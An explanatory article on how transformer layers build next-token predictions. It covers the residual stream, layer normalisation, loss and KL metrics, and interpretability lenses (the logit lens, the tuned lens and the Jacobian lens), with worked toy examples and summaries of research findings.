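# How transformer layers refine next-token predictions, and how each layer's contribution is measured

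## How does a transformer turn text into a next-token prediction?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as the standard architecture for large language models. Most of these models work from left to right, so the prediction at a position depends only on the text up to that position. To generate text, a program picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text passes through a stack of layers that share a design but have different learned numbers (weights). The model uses only the last layer's output to make the prediction. Researchers who study prediction layer by layer want to know how much of the final prediction is already present partway through the stack,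 and what each further layer adds.

### From text to hidden states

A transformer reads and predicts text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in and put out, each with an index number. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the text, called the token's embedding. It then keeps one vector per position, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro as having a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, hidden states of 7,168 numbers and 61 layers.

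Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. It adds a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions to the hidden state at each position, using weights computed from the hidden states. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width.

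Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a vector of the same width, and the model adds it on. Write $h_l$ for the hidden state after $l$ layers, so that $h_0$ is the embedding, and $F_l$ for what the next layer computes. The update, in the form that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use, is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

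(Strictly, $F_l$ stands for two successive additions, since the MLP's input already includes attention's output.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something close to its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part) and some MLP neurons remove earlier outputs in this way.

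### From the last hidden state to probabilities

Three operations turn the last hidden state $h_L$ into a prediction:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Before the learned scale and shift, (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), because normalisation removes the vector's overall size and keeps only its pattern. Many recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction.

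The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalised vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this matrix has more than 900 million entries.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable.

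Elhage and colleagues analyze a transformer with no layers, which embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, with no access to the rest of the text. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so any better prediction has to come from the layers.

Because the unembedding is a linear map and the residual stream is a sum, each logit can also be written as a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give one term for every attention head, one for every MLP and one for the original embedding. The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole residual stream, so this split is exact only if one treats that number as a constant. The terms also don't fully separate the components' contributions, because each layer's output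 depends on what earlier layers added.

### Where the normalisation sits

Transformers also normalise inside the stack, and the place where they do it decides whether the simple sum above is a fair description. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) puts the two main designs in one line each, with $f$ standing for either an attention part or an MLP:

- post-LN: $y = \mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$
- pre-LN: $y = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$

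The original 2017 transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 text-encoding model, were post-LN and awkward to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that a post-LN model has very large gradients near its output at the start of training, so it needs a warm-up period of tiny learning steps. In the paper's German-to-English translation test, a post-LN model scored 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Pre-LN models trained well without warm-up, and pre-LN became the standard choice.

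The difference matters for studying single layers as well as for ease of training. A post-LN model rescales the entire running sum after every addition, so an early layer's output is rescaled dozens of times before it reaches the top. In a pre-LN model, each part takes a normalised copy of the sum as its input and adds its output to the original sum, which is normalised only once, at the end. Belrose and colleagues call the pre-LN design "more unambiguously iterative" for this reason, and built their method mainly for it.

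The running sum, which normalisation leaves untouched between layers, tends to get longer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) cites observations that pre-LN hidden states can grow exponentially over the layers. A vector of length 1 can turn a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a state of length 100 by only about half a degree, and it is the state's direction that matters after the final normalisation. Each layer's share of the total therefore shrinks deeper in the stack, unless later layers add longer vectors. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution.

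Some of the newest models no longer use a plain sum of layer outputs. The Kimi team's Attention Residuals gives each layer a learned weighted average of earlier outputs instead of an unweighted sum, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) explains. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel copies of the residual stream and mixes them with learned matrices between layers. Most research on layer-by-layer prediction studies ordinary pre-LN models, which follow $h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$, so the results may not carry over unchanged to these newer designs.

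### Scoring a prediction

To say that one layer's prediction is better than another's, one needs a score. Four quantities come up again and again.

The cross-entropy loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 2 bits and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. The loss on a text is the average over its positions, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower that average.

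Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. An average loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, which a model would get by splitting its probability evenly among four tokens, including the correct one.

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, without reference to the token that came next. For a final distribution $p$ and an earlier layer's distribution $q$, it is the sum over all tokens of $p \log(p/q)$, which is zero only when the two are identical. If the final layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and an earlier layer gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.21 bits. Loss and KL divergence can rank layers differently. If a middle layer gives the correct token a higher probability than the final layer does, the middle layer has the lower loss on that token, but its divergence from the final layer is still above zero.

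The fourth is the accuracy of a linear probe. A probe is a small separate model that a researcher trains to recover a property, such as part of speech or sentiment, from the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that each layer needs a new probe and a set of labels to train it on. A more serious limitation is that a successful probe shows that a linear map can recover the information, but not that later layers use it. The logit lens needs no probe training because it applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to a middle layer's hidden state.

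### Equal factors and equal amounts

These scores can be used to examine the claim that each layer improves the prediction by a constant factor. In a hypothetical four-layer model, the probability of the correct token is 0.10 after the first layer, then 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 after the next three.

| After layer | Probability of correct token | Loss (bits) | Loss as a fraction of the previous loss | Perplexity |
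|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.32 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.25 |

The claim is true for probability, which doubles at each layer, and for perplexity, which halves. It is false for loss, which falls by an equal amount at each layer, exactly 1 bit, but not by an equal factor. The second layer leaves 70% of the previous layer's loss, while the fourth leaves 24%. The model is the same in all three descriptions. Loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so equal factors in probability or perplexity become equal steps in loss.

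Now suppose the loss halves at each layer from the same start: 3.32, 1.66, 0.83 and 0.42 bits. The probabilities are then 0.10, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, so the first step multiplies the probability by about 3.2, the next by 1.8 and the last by only 1.3. A fifth layer could halve the loss again, as could any layer after it, but it couldn't double a probability of 0.80, because a probability can't exceed 1.

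Switching from bits to nats multiplies every loss by the same number, so the ratios between losses stay the same. Moving the zero point changes the ratios. No model can predict real text perfectly, so one might reasonably measure how far each layer's loss lies above the final layer's loss. In the table, those distances are 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits, which give successive ratios of 0.67, 0.50 and 0. A claim that a quantity shrinks by a "constant factor" therefore needs to include the value it is shrinking towards.

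Researchers average the loss over thousands or millions of tokens, and this average can't be calculated from the average probability alone. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an average loss of 1 bit. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average probability, but their average loss is 1.74 bits. Doubling the average probability over a text therefore doesn't necessarily lower the average loss by 1 bit, and the relationship in the table holds only for individual tokens.

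A middle layer outputs a hidden state, so the table's probability for the correct token at that layer also depends heavily on how the state is decoded. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compares two ways of decoding the same hidden states in two models of 32 billion parameters each. A decoder with a trained correction for each layer ranked the model's eventual top token first at about 20% of positions after the first layer, and it showed steady progress through the later layers. The logit lens almost never found that token until the last layers, where its success rate jumped.

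He and Su propose a "law of equi-learning", in which a certain regression error falls by about the same factor at every layer. The law describes only that error, as they compute it, so it could hold exactly even if the loss followed a quite different pattern.

How much credit a layer gets also depends on the scale. Of the total change after the first layer in the table, the step from the third layer to the fourth accounts for one third of the fall in loss, 57% of the rise in probability, and exactly half of the rise in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the correct token's probability divided by that of all other tokens together, and are closer to how logits behave. These figures only record the prediction before and after a layer. Removing the second layer would change the inputs to the third and fourth, and so the vectors they add, so the loss might rise by much more or much less than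 the 1 bit by which it fell at the second layer.

For any real model, it remains to be measured how the prediction improves from the first layer to the last, using a specified metric and a specified method of decoding the hidden states. It also remains to be decided how to divide credit for the final prediction among the layers, since each layer works on a residual stream that earlier layers have already changed.

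## How does the logit lens read a prediction from a middle layer?

The logit lens decodes a middle layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which researchers can compare with the model's actual output. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in a post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*. A commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT had described essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

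### The derivation

The last hidden state is the state after layer $l$ plus everything that later layers add to the residual stream. The model's real logits are therefore

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

This equation is exact for a pre-LN model. Belrose and colleagues obtain the logit lens from it by setting the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_l)$$

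*U-Space* (2026) describes the same step as approximating the remaining layers by the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. After the last layer, none remain, so the lens gives exactly the model's output. At any earlier layer, the lens's error comes from the updates it leaves out.

A toy model has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The logit for A is the first number, the logit for B is the second, and the logit for C is minus their sum. (The example skips normalisation because layer normalisation would preserve only which number is larger.) In this example, the state after a middle layer is (2, 1), and the later layers together add (−1, 2).

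| State | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 |
| Last layer: (1, 3) | 1, 3, −4 | 0.12, 0.88, 0.001 |

The lens ranks A first at the middle layer, but the model's final output is B. The lens correctly shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, but this is a poor forecast of the final prediction. It also doesn't show whether the state (2, 1) already contained what the later layers needed to produce B.

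### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist worked mainly with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and, transposed, to unembed them. A vector at the bottom of the stack therefore decodes to roughly the input token, and a vector at the top decodes to the prediction. It was unclear whether the vectors in between would decode to anything sensible.

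In a logit lens reading of a passage from the GPT-3 paper's abstract, the earliest layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and the guesses mostly improved with depth. After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", an intermediate top guess was "million", but the model's final guess was a comma. After "an aut", the guess changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive".

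Besides each layer's top guess, nostalgebraist tracked the rank of the token that the model would finally put first. By the middle layers, that token was usually near the top, even when another token still ranked first. The KL divergence from the final output also fell fairly smoothly from layer to layer, except at the very bottom of the network.

The decoded distribution changed abruptly between the embedding and the output of the first layer, and the input token seemed to disappear immediately. By KL divergence, the distribution decoded after the first layer was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that decode mostly to input tokens to late layers that decode mostly to output tokens.

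Readers questioned this, and nostalgebraist added a section that qualifies it. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so it isn't a distance, and a sharp change in KL values between layers can't be read as a jump along a path. The divergence of the final output from the decoded embedding is also expected to be huge whenever the final output favours tokens other than the input token, because the decoded embedding puts nearly all its probability on the input token.

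The added section uses the input as the reference instead, which roughly measures how probable the input token is at each layer. The jump remained but was far smaller. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a list of 50,000. Their ranks also varied with context, and three commas in the same passage had very different trajectories. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the input token is no longer a likely output after one layer, though the hidden state often keeps a trace of it.

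The example that most puzzled nostalgebraist was a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it as far as "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the very last layers, even though the full phrase had appeared earlier in the text. At the first occurrence of "plasma", the layers preserved the input token strikingly well. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that this didn't easily explain why the layers preserved "G" and "PT" much less well at the first mention of GPT in the other passage.

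The late appearance of "plasma" has at least two possible explanations, which the lens can't distinguish. Attention may have copied the word to the last position only in the late layers, or it may have copied it earlier in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode as "plasma".

### Failures on other models

In the post, nostalgebraist notes that a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, but the lens would fail because the unembedding would no longer convert the middle layers' vectors into meaningful predictions. He thought GPT-2 avoids this largely because its layers add to a running sum, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout. He also suggested that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, contributes. But training only scores the last layer's output, so nothing directly requires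 the middle layers to be readable.

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar to GPT-3, but couldn't extract useful information with it. A variant that skips the middle layers but keeps the final one, $W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l))$, helped only partly. On the sample passage that Belrose and colleagues show for GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings aren't interpretable before layer 21.

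Their tests in 2023 found similar problems in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two models released in 2022. In both, the lens often returned the input token as its top guess in more than half the layers, whereas in GPT-2 it almost never did. A researcher who had tested only one of these models could have misjudged how quickly transformers in general discard the input.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's average bias. They averaged the lens's distribution and the final layer's distribution over a large sample of text, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the final layer does, even if the two often differed at particular positions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, differ by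 only 0.0068 bits.

One likely cause is that the lens sets the missing updates to zero. If the later layers in the toy model above add (−1, 2) on every text, the lens will always underrate B, and using (−1, 2) instead of zero would correct the error. Belrose and colleagues point out that real layers may also learn updates whose average is far from zero. Their method, the tuned lens, learns such a correction for each layer, along with a change of coordinates.

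The change of coordinates addresses representational drift, meaning that different layers can represent the same feature differently. Drift shows up in the covariance matrices of hidden states, which record how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. In Pythia 12B, these matrices grow less alike the more layers lie between them. The last layer's matrix also often differs sharply from those before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as if it were the last.

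Outlier dimensions, a few entries of the hidden state with very high variance, add to the problem. They are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. Through normalisation, such entries affect the lens's reading even when they have little to do with the next token. For example, if a state has 1,599 entries of about +1 or −1 and one entry of 200, its standard deviation is about 5, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to a fifth of their size while the outlier stays large. If later layers normally reduce that entry before the unembedding, it distorts the lens's reading but not the model's own output.

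### Can the readings be treated as beliefs?

nostalgebraist's post used "believes", in quotation marks, for what the lens displays at each step, as if the model were changing its mind from one layer to the next. Belrose and colleagues argue that the bias rules out one strict version of this description, in which the readings are the beliefs of a rational agent that updates on new evidence.

A rational agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Someone who expects to give rain a 60% chance tomorrow should already give it 60% today. Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives commas an average probability of 1%, while the final layer gives them 5% and is about right. Anyone who knew this could make money on average by repeatedly betting on commas at layer 10's odds. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts them is called a Dutch book, and being open to this kind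 of exploitation is a standard test of irrationality.

The argument counts against the trajectory as the logit lens decodes it, but it doesn't show that the network's computation is irrational, because the bias may come entirely from the decoding. Removing the bias wouldn't establish rationality either. For example, a lens that ignored the text and always returned the final layer's average token frequencies would have no bias, but its readings would be useless.

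### A poor reading and missing information

The toy model also shows why a layer may contain the answer even when the lens can't read it. The model's last state, (1, 3), gives B a probability of 0.88. Rotating that state by 90 degrees gives (−3, 1), with logits of −3, 1 and 2, so the lens assigns C a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27. The rotated state still holds the same information, because a later layer could rotate it back and restore B's probability to 0.88.

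Kongmanee (2025) states in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* that poor logit-lens performance at a layer doesn't mean the correct answer can't be decoded from that layer. The comparison by Lombardo and colleagues in the previous section is an example.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *LatentLens*, a study of language models that receive images as a series of vectors, one for each patch. They decoded these vectors at different layers and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five words described the patch or something related to it. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, the logit lens gave interpretable words for 24% of the vectors. Their own method, which also needs no training, compares each vector with stored hidden states for words in about three million captions, and it gave interpretable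 words for 68%. The logit lens ranks possible next tokens, and a word that describes an image patch needn't be one, so the result is better evidence about what the hidden states contain than about when the model's prediction forms.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tests another replacement, the Jacobian lens, on Anthropic's Claude models. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers, which the logit lens ignores. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens recovers readable content where the logit lens doesn't, although its readings are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

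### Why researchers still use it

The logit lens is still commonly used despite these problems. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls it a standard readout with a well-documented failure at middle layers. In response, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses a second decoder alongside the lens to study Huginn, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. The second decoder passes each state through Huginn's final two layers before unembedding it.

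In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to measure how close each layer's state is to one from which the answer can be read directly. The tuned lens adds a trained correction that compensates for the updates later layers will make, so it would obscure how far the state still is from that point.

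Their test used short stories about families that end in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so that the next token has to be one of 14 family words. Harder stories required the model to combine more relationships. Before measuring accuracy, they checked how much total probability the lens gave the 14 words at each layer. In every model they tried, from GPT-2 to Phi-4 and Llama 3, this total became very high about two-thirds of the way through the layers, then dipped in the final layers of almost all of them. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the top guess was correct on up to 50% of the hardest stories at middle layers but only 10% at the last layer, where the top guess was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they didn't use the model's chat format.

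Their defence supports claims about readability, but not about when a model works out the answer. The depth at which family words became readable differed between model families with similar architectures. Fully retraining GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task made the words readable much earlier, while lighter fine-tuning that changed only the attention parts left the depth about the same. Training evidently affects how early the states line up with the unembedding. If an answer becomes readable through the lens at layer 20 in one model and layer 30 in another, the second model may have computed it just as early but stored it in different coordinates.

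Comparisons within one model are safer, because much of the lens's error at a given layer is the same in both conditions. Kongmanee used the lens this way on questions about long sets of documents. He counted the layers between the point where the correct answer first became the top guess and the point where it remained the top guess. This gap was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the input.

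As with a linear probe, even a clear reading doesn't show that later layers use the information. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies models that loop through the same layers many times, defends the lens as a test of whether a hidden state already fits the model's own readout. But it treats a high score as evidence only of what the state represents, and pairs the readings with experiments that alter the hidden states to see whether the output changes.

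## What do trained lenses correct?

The logit lens leaves out whatever later layers add and decodes every layer as if it used the last layer's coordinates. A trained lens learns to correct for both. The best-known example, the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, trains a separate small map for each layer and applies it before the model's final normalisation and unembedding, which stay unchanged.

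### The map

The logit lens treats the missing updates from later layers as zero. Belrose and colleagues first replace that zero with a learned vector $b_l$, which gives $\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$. In the toy model from the previous section, a $b_l$ of (−1, 2) turns the middle state (2, 1) into the real last state, (1, 3).

A constant vector can't correct a difference in coordinates. If a middle layer holds every state rotated by 90 degrees, so that (1, 3) appears as (−3, 1), each state needs a different correction. The second step therefore adds a learned matrix $A_l$:

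$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

In the rotated example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) undoes the rotation. A matrix can also shrink some directions and stretch others, so $A_l$ can reduce the outlier dimensions that distort the logit lens through normalisation. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant is called an affine map, and Belrose and colleagues call each layer's pair $(A_l, b_l)$ a translator.

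Keeping the original unembedding, rather than training a new one for each layer, makes the trained part much smaller. In the largest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 1,600 numbers, $A_l$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues also found that training new unembeddings took considerably more steps and larger batches, and often resulted in worse perplexity.

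### The training target

Training leaves the language model's weights fixed and adjusts only the translators. For each layer, it minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big) \right]$$

A trained lens learns to match the model's own output, not the true next token. Suppose a hidden state contains evidence that Australia's capital is Canberra, but the later layers don't use it and the model predicts "Sydney". Training on the true next token would push the lens to find "Canberra", a prediction the model never makes. Training on the model's output pushes the lens toward "Sydney" instead.

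Each translator starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 66 million tokens in total. A full set of translators took less than an hour to train on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

Belrose and colleagues trained lenses for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters. Where they could, they trained and evaluated the lenses on separate portions of held-out text from each model's pretraining data. They scored each model on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens.

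### Perplexity and bias

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family. For Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity was lower at every layer and varied less between models. With BLOOM 560M, Belrose and colleagues also kept the final transformer layer in both lenses, as nostalgebraist had done for GPT-Neo. The tuned lens did better with or without that layer, so its advantage didn't come only from making up for the layer's absence.

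The tuned lens also had far less bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. This is unsurprising, since training minimises the average KL divergence and the bias can never exceed that average. The bias is limited in this way because averaging two sets of distributions before comparing them cannot increase the divergence. The lower bias removes one obstacle to treating the readings as the model's beliefs, but it reveals little about what the lens picks up from any particular text.

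### Using a lens on another layer or model

If the translators mainly correct for drifting coordinates, a translator trained on one layer should also work on layers with similar coordinates. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 12B. They applied each layer's translator to every other layer and measured the increase in cross-entropy loss, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalties were generally low, especially between nearby layers.

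The penalty tended to be lower between layers whose covariance matrices were more alike. The Spearman correlation between penalty and similarity, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.78. Penalties were also higher for translators trained on layers with the two large outlier dimensions and tested on layers without them than in the reverse direction. Both results fit the idea that the translators correct for coordinates and outliers.

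A lens can also work on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. Belrose and colleagues copied the translators from LLaMA 13B's lens to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and used them with Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text similar to LLaMA's training data, the copied lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, they found no significant difference between the two lenses. They concluded that fine-tuning barely changes the representations the lens uses, but their evidence comes from a single pair of models.

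### Does the lens use the same information as the model?

A probe can score well by relying on features that the model doesn't use in its own computation. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing hidden states and comparing the effects on the lens and on the model.

Their first test, causal basis extraction, looks for the directions in a hidden state that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction $v$, it replaces the state's component along $v$ with the average value over a dataset. (An average is safer than zero. If a component is always close to 50, it carries almost no information about the text, but setting it to zero would give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive.) The influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is the average KL divergence between the function's outputs before and after this erasure, $r(h, v)$:

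$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[ D_{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big) \right]$$

With the lens as $f$, the method searches for the most influential direction, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased these directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model, as some would be expected to if the lens relied on spurious features. The model was more sensitive than the lens overall. Erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model also used information that had almost no effect on the lens.

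The lens and the model could depend on the same direction in opposite ways. A change along that direction could make "dog" more likely in the lens's prediction but less likely in the model's output. The second test, stimulus-response alignment, replaces the part of the hidden state that lies along the ten directions that matter most to the lens with the same part of a state from a randomly chosen text. It then compares the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities (the stimulus) with the change in the model's (the response). The comparison uses a cosine similarity that gives rare tokens less weight. The similarity is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

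In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher at later layers, where less computation remains between the change and the output. The tuned lens also had somewhat higher alignment than the logit lens at every layer. Together, the tests are good evidence that the tuned lens does not rely on spurious features, though the figures come from small models.

### Can a lens run ahead of the model?

A trained lens may do some of the later layers' computation itself. Suppose the later layers in the toy model add twice the first number to the second, turning (2, 1) into (2, 5). After the middle layer, the numbers are still (2, 1), so the logit lens ranks A first. A tuned lens whose matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1) does the same addition as the later layers and ranks B first. It correctly forecasts the output, but a reader who took the result as the middle layer's prediction would place the model's change from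 A to B too early.

There are several replies to the objection, but none fully answers it. One is that an affine map works on one position at a time, so it can't fetch information from elsewhere in the text as attention does, and it can't apply the nonlinear functions inside an MLP. But it can still approximate any later step that is close to linear and uses only information already at that position.

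Training the lens to match the model's final output doesn't help much here. It avoids training the lens towards answers the model never gives, but it also favours a lens that performs the model's later steps early, because doing so brings its reading closer to that output. Such a lens can also pass the causal tests, as in the example above, where the lens and the model depend on the first number in exactly the same way.

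The low penalties for moving translators between nearby layers are better evidence that a translator doesn't mainly carry out the particular steps that follow its own layer. If it did, moving it to a later layer would repeat steps the model had already taken. However, a single layer often changes the state only a little, so repeating one layer's work might add little to the penalty anyway.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, provides stronger evidence for the objection. They compared lenses on prompts that require Claude to work out an unstated intermediate fact. In one prompt, the intermediate fact was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers onwards. The paper's own Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".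 The tuned lens also picked up "Mars" at some layers, but ranked it below the predicted output.

Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then returns the most likely token of that kind. They found it less useful than either of the other lenses for studying intermediate computation.

They also found that, in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the vector $b_l$. When they removed $b_l$, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readings fell to near zero. Because $b_l$ is the same for every text, much of the improvement in perplexity in these layers may come from better default guesses, such as common words and punctuation, rather than from extracting more information from the text. Better default guesses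 may also explain part of the success in early layers of the trained decoder that Lombardo and colleagues tested.

A tuned-lens score at a layer measures how well an affine map can predict the model's final output from that layer's state. A good score doesn't mean the model has already formed the prediction, so scores can change smoothly across layers even if the model works out the answer in a few sudden steps.

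### Recurrent networks

The tuned lens relies on a residual stream, which some models without attention also have. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested the lens on Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). Both are recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size summary of earlier text from one position to the next, and both use the same pre-LN design as most recent transformers.

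Tuned lenses have also been trained for three Mamba models, with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. All four were pretrained on the Pile, the same text collection used for the Pythia transformers. As in transformers, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. Since Mamba and RWKV don't use attention, the steady fall doesn't depend on it.

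In Mamba, the lenses decoded the earliest states as the input token, and the logit lens had much higher perplexity on those states than in RWKV. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. That can't be the whole explanation, because the logit lens almost never returns the input token in GPT-2, which also shares the matrix. The early layers of Mamba and GPT-2 must also differ in how much of the input token's embedding they leave in place.

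### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also puts a matrix in front of the unembedding, but Gurnee and colleagues calculate that matrix from the model's own derivatives, without training it to match the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, it records how much each entry of the final hidden state would change if one made a tiny change to each entry of a middle layer's state. The J-lens averages these tables:

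$$J_l = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \geq t} \; \frac{\partial h_L^{(s)}}{\partial h_l^{(t)}}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_l h_l)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the middle-layer state and $s$ is the position of the final state, which can be $t$ or any later position. The default version averages over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text resembling pretraining data. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

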